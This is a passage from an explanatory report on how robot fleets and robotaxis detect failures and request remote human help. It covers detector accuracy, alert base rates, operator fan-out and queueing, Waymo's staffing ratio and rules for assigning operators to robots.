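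These scores do not show whether the alarm comes in time. To measure that, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had an AI model mark the moment of failure in each video and counted only alarms at or before it. Their detector, VLA-TuG, resembles SAFE but learns only from the part of a failed run before things go wrong. The table gives the share of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A detector that sounded alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20 percent.

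| Detector | Familiar tasks, simulation | New skills, simulation | New tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| SAFE (version with memory) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 25.8 |

Distance works well on familiar tasks but much worse on new skills, presumably because even successful runs of a new skill look unusual. On the real arm, even the best detector was only slightly better than chance, though these results are noisy because each test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the threshold.

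Several of these detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, using successful runs for calibration. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest failure score in each successful run and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 2 percent requires at least 49 successful runs. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) let the threshold change during a run, since scores naturally drift as a task progresses. Both approaches limit false alarms but not missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

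Podolinsky and colleagues close this gap by requiring one threshold to meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection, with 90 percent confidence. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that, so a company can learn before deployment that its detector is not good enough. No threshold qualified in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated set-ups, even with false-alarm limits between 15 and 50 percent. Where a threshold did qualify, it met both requirements every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks it met the false-alarm limit in only 40 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the limit, compared with at most 21 percent for the older methods.

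### When failures are rare

Tests of failure detectors usually include far more failures than a working fleet would have. In the main simulated data that Podolinsky and colleagues used, 1,258 of 2,180 runs failed, and on their real robot arm, 254 of 399 did.

Suppose instead that a fleet completes 10,000 task runs and 0.5 percent of them fail. Its detector, which is much better than those in the table, catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good runs. It therefore catches about 47 of the 50 failing runs and flags 199 of the 9,950 good ones. Operators receive about 246 alerts, and only 19 percent of them are for actual failures.

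Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is the share of runs that fail, TPR the share of failures caught and FPR the share of good runs wrongly flagged, then

P(failure | alert) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When the failure rate π is 0.5 percent, 19 percent of alerts are real. At 58 percent, the rate in the simulated data, more than 98 percent of the same detector's alerts would be real. To make half of all alerts real in the working fleet, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent without missing any more failures. Improving the robots' policy makes this target harder to reach, because halving the number of failures would leave operators with about 24 real alerts among the same 199 false ones.

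### Asking too often or too rarely

Alerts can be worth their cost even when few of them are real. If p is the chance of failure, L the loss that an operator would prevent and c the cost of a request, the robot should ask for help when p × L is greater than c. If a request costs $1 in labour and delay and a failure would cost $1,000, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1 percent, even though nearly all of its requests will be unnecessary. If the failure is a dropped parcel that costs $5, the robot should ask only when the chance is above 20 percent. At these costs, the 246 alerts in the example above would save a robotaxi company about $47,000, while a warehouse would roughly break even.

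This favours a low threshold for cars, and Waymo's cars do sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed. But the formula treats the burden of each request as fixed, when it rises as requests pile up, because robots wait longer and somebody has to decide which one to help first. Operators who find that four alerts in five are false may also start approving plans without checking them carefully. Even careful operators make mistakes, and if they wrongly change one good plan in a hundred, the 199 false alerts would lead them to spoil about two good runs, nearly as many as the number of failures the detector misses.

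Hoque and colleagues measured the effects of badly timed requests in a small study. Ten people each helped three simulated robots with the peg task and played a card-matching game between requests. With SafeDAgger, an older trigger based on how far the robot's action was likely to differ from a person's, they received 22.1 requests on average, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they received 7.9 requests, the robots completed 9.2 tasks, and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 17.7. When the participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game and decided when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks. The study is too small to determine how a control room should work, but it shows that more requests do not necessarily lead to more useful help.

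Raising the threshold for requesting help reduces interruptions but lets more failures through. The company immediately benefits from shorter queues and fewer operators, while the harm from those failures may not appear in its records.

### Failures that send no request

A silent failure is one that the robot's software does not flag, like that of the confused car that Koopman worries about. Silent failures are the weak point of any system that waits for robots to ask for help, because a more attentive operator, a faster connection or a shorter queue makes no difference if the robot never sends a request.

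Help requests also don't show how common silent failures are. In the example, the company knows that operators confirmed about 47 failures. It cannot tell from those requests whether there were 50 failures in total or 100, so it doesn't know whether its detector catches 95 percent of them or 47 percent. A drop in requests might mean that the policy has improved or that the detector has got worse. A software update can cause both at once if it changes the internal numbers that the detector uses.

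At the rates in the example, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day would have about 15 silent failures a day. Many would be harmless, such as stopping slightly too far from the kerb, but a few might not be.

An independent monitor can catch some of a robot's failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to judge from recent camera frames whether the robot is failing. Because this model does not use the policy's internal numbers, it may detect a mistake even when those numbers look normal. *ReAP* (2026) instead predicts the consequences of a movement and checks them for signs of failure before the robot makes it.

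Independence is hard to achieve, though. A monitor that uses the same dirty camera as the main detector will probably miss the same obstacle. If a monitor catches 80 percent of the failures that the main detector misses, the 2.5 silent failures in the example fall to 0.5. But if half of them have a cause that neither system can detect, 1.5 remain. Monitors also add false alarms. The camera monitor counts a run as a failure if any single check is positive, so an error rate of 0.1 percent per check would wrongly flag almost 10 percent of good runs that involve 100 checks. Measuring the result directly is better where possible. A scale further down a warehouse line can detect a missing item regardless of the arm software's confidence.

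Companies can also have people review a random sample of runs in which the robot didn't ask for help. This is the most direct way to estimate the silent failure rate, but in the 3,000-car fleet, checking 1 percent of unflagged trips means watching nearly 600 recordings a day to find about one silent failure a week. Reviewers would find more failures by choosing trips that scored just under the threshold. Some of the sample still has to be random, because choosing only those trips would miss cases where the software was wrong but had high confidence.

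Reports from the public do not depend on the robot's software. For example, anyone can check the company's count of violations around Austin school buses against the school district's count. But outsiders report only what they can see and recognise as wrong, usually after the event. The company also has to receive the report quickly and match it to a particular vehicle and time, which is difficult if callers cannot get through.

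## How many robots one operator can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle at once. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot performs acceptably on its own, and interaction time (IT), which is how long an operator needs to get it working properly again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive fan-out by asking how many other robots the operator can help while the first one runs alone. The answer is NT/IT, and counting the first robot gives

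Fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a delivery robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the operator can help 20 others while it runs. One operator can therefore handle 21 robots, a number called the fan-out. Each robot needs 1 minute in every 21, just under 5 percent of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's attention demand in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and fan-out is 1 divided by it.

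This is an upper limit, reached only if the operator never pauses and each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last. Real requests come at irregular times. If run times and help times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of the 21 robots waits a little over three minutes per request on average, even though the operator is idle 13 percent of the time.

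Crandall and colleagues point out that neglect time is shorter when the standard for acceptable performance is higher. Suppose a robotaxi needs help every 20 minutes to avoid blocking traffic, but only once an hour to avoid stranding its passenger. With one-minute interactions, its fan-out is 21 by the first standard and 61 by the second.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to help all the others. A team of ten delivery robots that each need a minute of help and a drone that needs attention every five minutes would fail this test, because helping the delivery robots takes ten minutes. The test is strict, since the operator could return to the drone several times in each round, but it shows that one demanding robot can limit an operator even when the average robot needs little help.

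### What the experiments measured

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) uses a slightly different equation, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, including while the operator is still dealing with it. If the delivery robot keeps moving while it gets help, its activity time is 21 minutes and its fan-out is again 21. If it stands still, its fan-out is 20, because one of the 21 robots is always stopped. The two equations differ only in that the second counts only working robots.

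Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. They first paid students to take part, but some made little effort, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people each ran eight races with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. They then repeated the races in mazes with fewer obstacles.

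| Simulated robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

In the harder maze, one operator could keep about three and a half times as many robots moving when the robots could plan a path. Switching to the easier maze nearly doubled the fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) of the planning robots but helped the simplest ones much less. A fleet's fan-out in wide suburban streets is therefore a poor guide to how many operators it would need in a crowded city centre.

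Screen resolution and robot speed also affected fan-out. When a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around the maze, the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

Much of an interaction takes place in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They estimated interaction time by dividing activity time by measured fan-out. In the first two sets of races, the estimates were similar for all three types of robot, as they expected because the controls were identical. This supports the equation only indirectly. The estimates also shifted when fan-out was very low, and the simulated robots never crashed, which probably made people trust them more than they would trust real machines.

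The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because operators gave them short, easy goals and redirected them before they reached a dead end. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation, argues that older models share this flaw and are too optimistic because neglect time mixes a robot's ability with human behaviour. It separates the two, so that the robot's ability sets the upper limit and the operator's habits help determine how close a team gets to it. For example, if an operator takes 20 seconds to tell a car which lane is closed and then watches for another 10 seconds to make sure it gets past the cones, the extra watching reduces fan-out by about a third.

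Crandall and colleagues measured the two times separately. Forty students drove simulated robots through mazes, and the software repeatedly interrupted them with arithmetic problems or a second robot, leaving each robot without attention for a set period. After 30 seconds, a robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of its capacity, while the performance of robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction had fallen to nearly zero.

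The advantage was smaller with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between interactions. The robot did not always know exactly where it was, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints. The robot performed better at first with junction-by-junction instructions, but its performance declined faster when the student looked away.

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a search with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed instructions at each junction, people finished much sooner than predicted because they stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any that had nothing to do. This worked because any robot could collect any target, whereas a taxi company can't ignore a car with a passenger in it.

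### Time spent waiting

Both equations assume that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

One minute of waiting reduces the delivery robots' fan-out from 21 to 11, and three minutes reduces it to 6. In the original formula, halving the interaction time helps about as much as doubling the neglect time. But once each robot waits a minute, halving the interaction time raises fan-out only from 11 to about 14, while doubling the neglect time raises it to 21.

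Waiting time consists of the time a robot waits while the operator helps another robot and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The robot also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time.

In a simulated military mission, 12 people each supervised four drones. Drones waited in the queue for an average of 35 seconds, but when a drone needed help and nobody noticed, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including waiting time in the prediction reduced the number of drones one operator could handle in the busier sessions by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The 36 percent reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

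More help from the software did not always increase people's capacity. One version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble, and queues built up late in the mission. Only three people used each version, so the study is weak evidence about which design is best.

The formula treats all waiting as lost operator time. That makes sense when a robot waits because an idle operator hasn't noticed its problem. But when a robot waits because the operator is busy with another one, the formula counts the same minute twice, as interaction with one robot and as waiting for the other. Under the random timing described earlier, an operator could handle about 13 delivery robots with an average queue of one minute. The formula gives 11, which is too low for what Cummings and Mitchell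 present as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

The formula is also awkward to use for planning because waiting time depends on the number of robots. A company that measures an average wait of one minute with ten robots can't assume the same wait with twenty. It needs to predict the wait by modeling the control room as a queue.

### The control room as a queue

In a robot-initiated system, each help request goes to a free operator or waits in a queue. Erlang C, the standard formula telephone companies used to decide how many operators an exchange needed, also works for a control room.

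Suppose 1,000 vehicles each make one request an hour, and each request takes an operator 60 seconds on average. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 16.7 operators busy without a break. This number is the load, a. If c operators are on duty and S is the average handling time, the chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A), where A = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a),

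and the average wait across all requests is

P(wait) × S / (c − a).

With 20 operators on duty, about 34 percent of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is 6 seconds. The table gives the results for other staffing levels.

| Operators on duty | Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59 | 98% | 91% | 2 min 43 s |
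| 18 | 56 | 93% | 67% | 30 s |
| 20 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 6 s |
| 22 | 45 | 76% | 15% | 1.7 s |
| 24 | 42 | 69% | 6% | 0.5 s |

Seventeen operators can just about handle 1,000 requests an hour, but cars wait nearly three minutes on average. Adding one more operator cuts the average wait to 30 seconds, while going from 22 to 24 saves only about a second. Some cars wait much longer than the average. With 20 operators, about 12 requests an hour still wait for more than a minute, and any of those cars could be blocking a junction.

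The last two operators in the table may still be worth having because they reduce the others' workload. Several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The fleet needs 24 operators to stay below that level. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing independent robots, also found signs in a simulation that people may be more effective below full capacity. If so, the practical fan-out in this example is about 42, rather than the 60 given by the basic formula.

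The size of the shared operator pool matters as much as the ratio of vehicles to operators. A single operator with 50 vehicles has the same ratio as 20 operators with 1,000, and is busy for the same share of the time. But 83 percent of requests to the single operator wait, for an average of five minutes. Waits are shorter in a large pool because somebody is usually about to finish. A start-up therefore needs more operators per car than a large company to give the same service, even if its software is just as good.

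Dividing a pool into specialists loses some of this benefit. If the 20 operators worked as two separate teams of ten, each handling half the requests, the average wait would rise from 6 seconds to about 18. Waymo's certification levels should reduce mistakes, but a car with a difficult request may have to wait even when agents with a lower certification are free.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so it does not cover surges in which many cars need help for the same reason. It also assumes that every request waits until someone answers it, but Waymo's cars often resolve the situation before an operator responds, which shortens the queue.

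### Ratios for other robots

The same calculation gives very different results for other machines. The figures below for the warehouse arm and the pavement robot are invented to show the range.

A warehouse arm that picks 600 parcels an hour and needs help with one in a hundred makes six requests an hour. If an operator can mark a place to grip in ten seconds, each arm needs one minute of attention an hour, so one operator can handle 60 arms, a fan-out of 60. A pavement robot might need a remote driver for two minutes in every ten, mainly to cross roads, which gives a fan-out of 5. A robot that someone controls directly throughout a task has a fan-out of about 1. Olsen and Wood make this point about an ordinary car, which moves only while its driver is paying attention.

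Cummings and Mitchell report that in earlier simulations one person controlled 1 to 12 drones, depending on how much the drones could do alone. The range for ground vehicles was 1 to 8. These experiments are around two decades old, so they are weak evidence of what current drones can do. But waiting time still limits how many drones one operator can handle, because a drone with ten minutes of battery left cannot wait fifteen minutes for help. A company whose drones need an answer within seconds must have enough operators to keep even the longest waits within that limit, so each operator will handle fewer drones than the average workload would allow.

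### What Waymo's ratio means

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43. No other company that wrote to Senator Markey gave a number. May Mobility said only that it employed a relatively small number of agents. Waymo gives both figures in its letter but lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the confidential information it won't share, presumably meaning more detailed ratios, such as those for each role or shift.

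The agents work as a shared pool, so the ratio of 43 to 1 indicates how much help is available for the whole fleet, not how many cars each agent looks after. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis".

The ratio also counts only agents who are on duty, but it includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or waiting for repairs. Waymo does not say how many of its 3,000 cars are on the road at a time, but its weekly mileage allows a rough estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour across the fleet. If a working car averages 15 miles per hour including stops, about 1,600 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The figure would be 34 per agent at an average of 10 miles per hour and 17 at 20 miles per hour. More cars are presumably out at busy times,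 and Waymo says in its letter that it uses request data by city and time of day to plan staffing.

The 70 agents also don't all do the same job. A crash may occupy a member of the Event Response Team far longer than a routine question occupies another agent. If, for illustration, 20 of the 70 were on that team, the fleet would have 60 cars for each remaining agent. The count excludes the roadside crews who retrieve stuck cars, so a company could make its ratio look better by sending a crew whenever a remote session took too long.

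Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much remote help its cars can be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Across 400,000 weekly paid trips, that is about 106 seconds per trip, or 74 seconds if agents are busy 70 percent of the time. This is too little time for agents to steer the cars through most of their journeys.

But 74 seconds per paid trip is enough for about five 15-second interactions. Cars drive about ten miles per paid trip, including miles without a passenger, so the staffing would allow a human answer every two miles. It would also allow one every hundred miles, with many agents idle and ready for an emergency. The ratio of 43 to 1 is therefore consistent with very different levels of autonomy.

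### The missing request rate

Outsiders can't check any of these ratios without knowing how often cars request help, and all seven companies refused to give that information to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices.

The companies give different reasons for not disclosing the numbers. Waymo says they would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. May says its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Interiano, writing for Aurora, says only that the frequency varies and that the company has the procedures it needs.

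May's objection is partly valid. One company might count every automatic request, another only those that reach a person, and a third only those that change the car's route. But a common definition would solve much of this problem, and if the rate changes quickly, that is a reason to report it regularly.

Requests can fall much faster than operators' workload. Waymo says improvements to its software have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, without saying by how much. Suppose that nine out of ten requests take 30 seconds each and the tenth takes five and a half minutes. If better software eliminates the nine short ones, requests fall by 90 percent but the time spent on them falls by only 45 percent. Each operator could then handle about 1.8 times as many cars, rather than ten times as many.

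A useful disclosure would therefore include the number of requests that reach a person in the busiest hour, the average time each one takes, and the number of operators qualified to answer them. Those figures are enough to apply the Erlang formula. The share of requests that wait longer than a set time, such as 30 seconds, would be better because it measures delays directly and includes the effects of surges and staff absences.

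Companies probably have most of these numbers already. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its tacticians are in real time. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is a sensible safeguard because fewer cars soon make fewer requests. But a company could then report short waits because it had taken cars off the road, so it would have to report the number of cars in service alongside any figures on waiting.

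Companies may keep such data unpublished for commercial reasons, but a regulator or an independent auditor could still check them in private. Waymo has already let TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spend several days at one of its remote assistance centres. According to Waymo's letter, the 2025 audit examined training, daily practice, and whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. The letter does not mention checking whether there were enough agents.

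## Deciding which robot gets an operator first

In the example of 20 operators for 1,000 vehicles, about a third of requests have to wait. When several robots are waiting, an allocation rule decides which gets the next free operator. The simplest rule is first come, first served, but it would leave a taxi that blocks a fire station waiting behind one that had requested help with parking earlier. A better rule has to score the robots, and the published rules differ mainly in what the score measures.

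### Interactive fleet learning

Hoque and colleagues formally defined the problem in their 2022 paper on Fleet-DAgger and called it interactive fleet learning. The fleet has N robots and M operators, as before, and its shared policy learns from the operators' corrections. At each time step, the allocation rule fills in a grid with a row for every robot and a column for every operator, using a 1 where the operator is helping that robot and a 0 everywhere else. No row or column can contain more than one 1, so robots and operators are always matched one to one.

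The operator either controls the robot remotely or performs a hard reset. A robot needs a hard reset once it has violated a constraint, which in the paper means entering a state it cannot leave by itself.

A good allocation rule gets a lot of work out of the fleet for little of the operators' time. The paper measures this as the return on human effort, or ROHE. In its experiments, where each completed task counts as one success, the formula amounts to

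ROHE = (M / N) × successes / (1 + operator time),

with operator time in hundreds of timesteps. Suppose 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks, and ten operators spend a total of 1,000 timesteps helping them. Operator time is then 10, and the return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 11, or about 45. A rule that achieved the same 5,000 successes with 500 timesteps of help would score about 83.

The 1 in the formula avoids division by zero, but it makes the measure unreliable when operators do very little. A fleet that completed only 500 tasks with no help would score 50, which beats the fleet that completed 5,000. In one of the paper's tests, a version of the rule that used only uncertainty similarly had a high return early on, when it called for very little help and the robots completed few tasks.

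The measure is also a poor guide to staffing. If the company in the example hired ten more operators who did nothing, M would double and the return would rise from 45 to 91. ROHE works best for comparing rules that use the same staff over a long run, which is mainly how Hoque and colleagues use it.

### How Fleet-DAgger assigns operators

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules that share one loop and differ only in how they score robots. At each timestep, the loop works as follows:

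1. The software gives every robot a priority score, using the robot's current state and the current policy, and sorts the robots from highest to lowest.
2. An operator who is partway through a hard reset, or who has not yet spent the minimum time on a remote control session, stays with the same robot.
3. An operator whose minimum time is up also stays if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Each remaining operator goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

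The minimum time stops operators from jumping between robots whose scores are nearly equal. The simulations used a minimum of five timesteps. In tests of values from 1 to 500, a minimum of one timestep lowered the return because operators handed back control too early, and minimums of 20 or more lowered it because operators stayed with a robot longer than necessary.

The paper compares five ways of scoring the robots.

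| Rule | Which robots get help, in order |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Only robots that need a hard reset |
| Random | Robots that draw the highest random numbers, above a cutoff |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | The most uncertain robots, then those that need a hard reset |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with the highest combined score for uncertainty and likely failure, then those that need a hard reset |
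| C.U.R. | Robots that need a hard reset, then the most uncertain, then those most at risk of needing a reset |

The researchers' own proposal, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), puts failed robots first because an idle robot produces nothing. Robots whose policy is uncertain come next because they are in situations where it has few examples to follow. Robots at risk come third, ahead of those doing well, because a short session of remote control can prevent an expensive reset.

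The order matters most when operators are scarce. Suppose one delivery robot has fallen over, another is uncertain about its route through a building site, and a third is on a familiar street but close to the edge of the kerb. If only one operator is free, C.U.R. assigns them to the fallen robot, while Fleet-EnsembleDAgger assigns them to the one in the building site. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger might assign them to the robot near the kerb if its chance of failure is high enough.

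C.U.R. makes an exception at the start of training. For the first 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 timesteps in the simulations, it leaves failed robots where they are and has operators control other robots remotely. It does this because a poorly trained robot would soon fail again, while demonstrations improve the policy for the whole fleet. This makes sense in a simulation, but a company could hardly leave its taxis blocking a street while operators collected training data elsewhere.

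### A large gain in simulation and a small one on real arms

Hoque and colleagues tested the rules on three simulated tasks: two-legged walking, four-legged walking and handling a cube with a robot hand. Each run had 100 robots and 10 supervisors and lasted 10,000 timesteps, and the results are averages of three runs. The supervisors were fully trained software, not people. Robots completed the most tasks under C.U.R. in all three environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other rules. Robots under C.U.R. also needed fewer hard resets on the walking tasks but more on the hand task, possibly because that task was so hard that each reset mainly gave the robot another chance to drop the cube.

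The team then tested the rules on four real robot arms with two human operators. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target, and the researchers ran each rule three times for 250 timesteps. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin.

They give two reasons for the smaller gap. The network that estimates risk is harder to train on camera images than on the compact data available in the simulation. People also vary their choices when several are equally good. If pushing the cube left and then up works as well as pushing it up and then left, a person may demonstrate both. The robot then appears uncertain about which to do, and C.U.R. may send it an operator it doesn't need. The software supervisors did not cause this problem because they always gave the same answer in the same situation.

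The second reason is likely to matter for real fleets, since a taxi often has two good ways around a parked van. The two people in the physical test were also the paper's authors, who knew the system well. The 8.8 figure therefore applies to software supervised by software, and the evidence from real robots supports only a modest advantage.

### Where control rooms differ from the model

Hoque and colleagues list several assumptions that limit their results. They assume that operators switch between robots instantly and have perfect situation awareness, meaning they immediately grasp what surrounds a robot and what will happen next. They also assume that all operators act alike, the robots do not affect one another, every hard reset takes the same time, and the network causes no delay.

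Assuming that operators can switch between robots instantly probably makes the rules that move them most often look better than they are. If an operator needs three timesteps to understand a scene before giving five timesteps of useful help, only 62.5 percent of the session is useful. The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) concludes that it remains unclear how to get timely help to a fleet of humanoids, because Fleet-DAgger leaves out switching time and network delay.

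Dividing the work can reduce switching. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, two people typically supervise twelve robots. One only controls robots remotely, while the other stays on the floor, resets them and uses a portable keyboard to mark those that need the remote operator. Each person keeps to one kind of task and is easier to train. The drawback is that one person can be idle while robots wait for the other.

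Operators also differ from one another. *IIFL* (2023) keeps the rest of the Fleet-DAgger set-up but lets each person respond to a situation in their own way. In *Attune* (2026), a study of people watching several robots, gaze patterns varied between participants, which suggests that some operators will notice the same problem sooner than others. Jo, Wang and colleagues built software that shifts work between operators during a mission according to their performance (*Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, 2023). After an experiment with 32 people on a camera-monitoring task, they recommended asking operators for consent before moving work between them.

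Sometimes only certain people can help. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that chooses between remote operators and workers near the robot, taking into account the nearby workers' other duties. For instance, a remote operator cannot pick a cable up off the floor, but a nearby worker can. An allocation rule for this kind of workplace has to match robots with people, which is harder than ranking the robots in a single list.

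The limit of one robot per operator can be too strict when the operator only gives advice. An operator can suggest a path to one car and turn to another while the first car follows it. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works with one to four requests open at once, and they were most satisfied with two. However, the satisfaction ratings don't show whether handling two requests is safe, and mistakes in the simulator couldn't cause collisions in real traffic.

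Robots in a fleet can block each other even when their tasks are separate. Suppose two taxis are stuck in a narrow street, one behind the other, and the rear one is slightly more uncertain. A rule that scores each taxi's uncertainty separately sends an operator to the rear one first, even though it cannot move until the front one does. A better score would also include how many vehicles each robot is blocking.

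Helping one robot can also take others away from their work. In *FlyKites* (2025), a team of robots explores places where communication is poor, and when one asks for help, others stop exploring to relay its signal to the operator.

### Learning from an operator's own choices

Fleet-DAgger uses a preset ranking of which signs of trouble matter most. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) instead learns the ranking from an operator. The operator first supervises four robots, few enough to watch properly, and chooses which one to control. The software learns from these choices and then makes such choices for the operator in a fleet of twelve.

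It assumes that the operator unconsciously gives each robot a score, φ, for how useful it would be to take control of it. The chance of choosing robot i out of n robots is

P(i) = e^φᵢ / (e^φ₁ + … + e^φₙ).

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator chooses them with probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. During training, the software receives only the choices and adjusts a small neural network until its scores make those choices likely. Each robot's score depends only on its own state, so the same network can score twelve robots as easily as four.

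The formula treats each choice as a comparison between robots, because a robot the operator passed over may have needed help almost as badly as the one they chose. A simpler method, which learns to separate situations where the operator stepped in from those where they did not, would wrongly classify the other robot as fine. In tests with a simulated operator whose true scores the researchers knew, the comparison method picked the right robot 79 percent of the time and the simpler method 32 percent.

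Twelve people then tried the system on a video game in which robots had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. They controlled twelve robots, either choosing for themselves or letting the software switch them to a new robot every 15 timesteps. The teams did significantly better when the software chose. Participants also found the work easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. In an earlier trial, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people tended to find this confusing and preferred to have it switch them automatically.

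The test on real hardware was much smaller. One of the researchers steered as many as three small robots around a course, with a model trained on two. Automatic switching helped again, but a test with one person and three robots is weak evidence for how it would work in a control room.

The method's main weakness is that it copies the operator's judgement, including any mistakes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the software can at best match a person who chooses poorly. People may also use a different strategy with twelve robots than with four. A few hours with four robots may include no emergencies, so the model would have no examples of how the operator ranks them. Hoque and colleagues add that even four robots can be hard for one person to monitor.

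### Putting a price on an operator's time

A company that keeps good records can calculate priorities without imitating anyone. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats allocation as a restless bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with limited time must decide which machines to play, and in the restless version, each machine's odds keep changing even while nobody plays it. A robot's situation can also change while it has no operator, because it may finish its task or get stuck.

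In the model, a delivery robot travels through a series of waypoints. At each one it is either working or stuck, and its chances of moving on, staying put or failing are known, both with and without an operator. Each time step costs money, and costs more when the robot is stuck. The aim is to minimise the total cost.

An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the fleet grows. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, two at each waypoint plus the destination. Twenty-five such robots have about 10²⁹ combinations of states, and an exact solution must give the best operator assignment for each combination.

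The Whittle index avoids this because it is calculated for one robot at a time. The calculation assumes a fixed penalty for every step the robot spends with an operator. Help is worthwhile if the penalty is low but not if it is very high, and the index is the penalty at which the robot does equally well with or without help. The software calculates the index for every state in advance, then assigns the M operators to the robots with the M highest positive values.

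The index can favor a robot whose delay is not the most expensive. In a simple example, robot A costs $4 for each minute it is stuck, and an operator has a 50 percent chance of freeing it in any given minute. Robot B costs $6 a minute, but the chance is only 20 percent. If neither needs more help once it is free, the index is proportional to the cost per minute times the chance of freeing the robot in that minute. That gives 2 for A and 1.2 for B, so the operator should help A first. Freeing A takes two minutes on average and freeing B takes five, so the expected total cost is $50 if A goes first and $58 if B does.

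The full index also accounts for later parts of the robot's journey, so it can send an operator to a robot that is still working but about to enter a difficult stretch. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, which were small enough to solve exactly, the index rule's objective value stayed within 1.13 times the minimum. In larger fleets of up to 25 robots, it beat rules that looked one or two steps ahead. The most obvious rule, which sends operators to stuck robots and picks at random when there are too many, performed worst. With nine robots and three operators, the index rule took under two microseconds to choose, while the rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

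The weakest assumption is that the probabilities are known. A company may have enough records to estimate how often its robots get stuck at a busy crossing, but it has none for a crossing that flooded this morning. Dahiya and colleagues also assume, as Hoque and colleagues do, that operators are identical and robots are independent.

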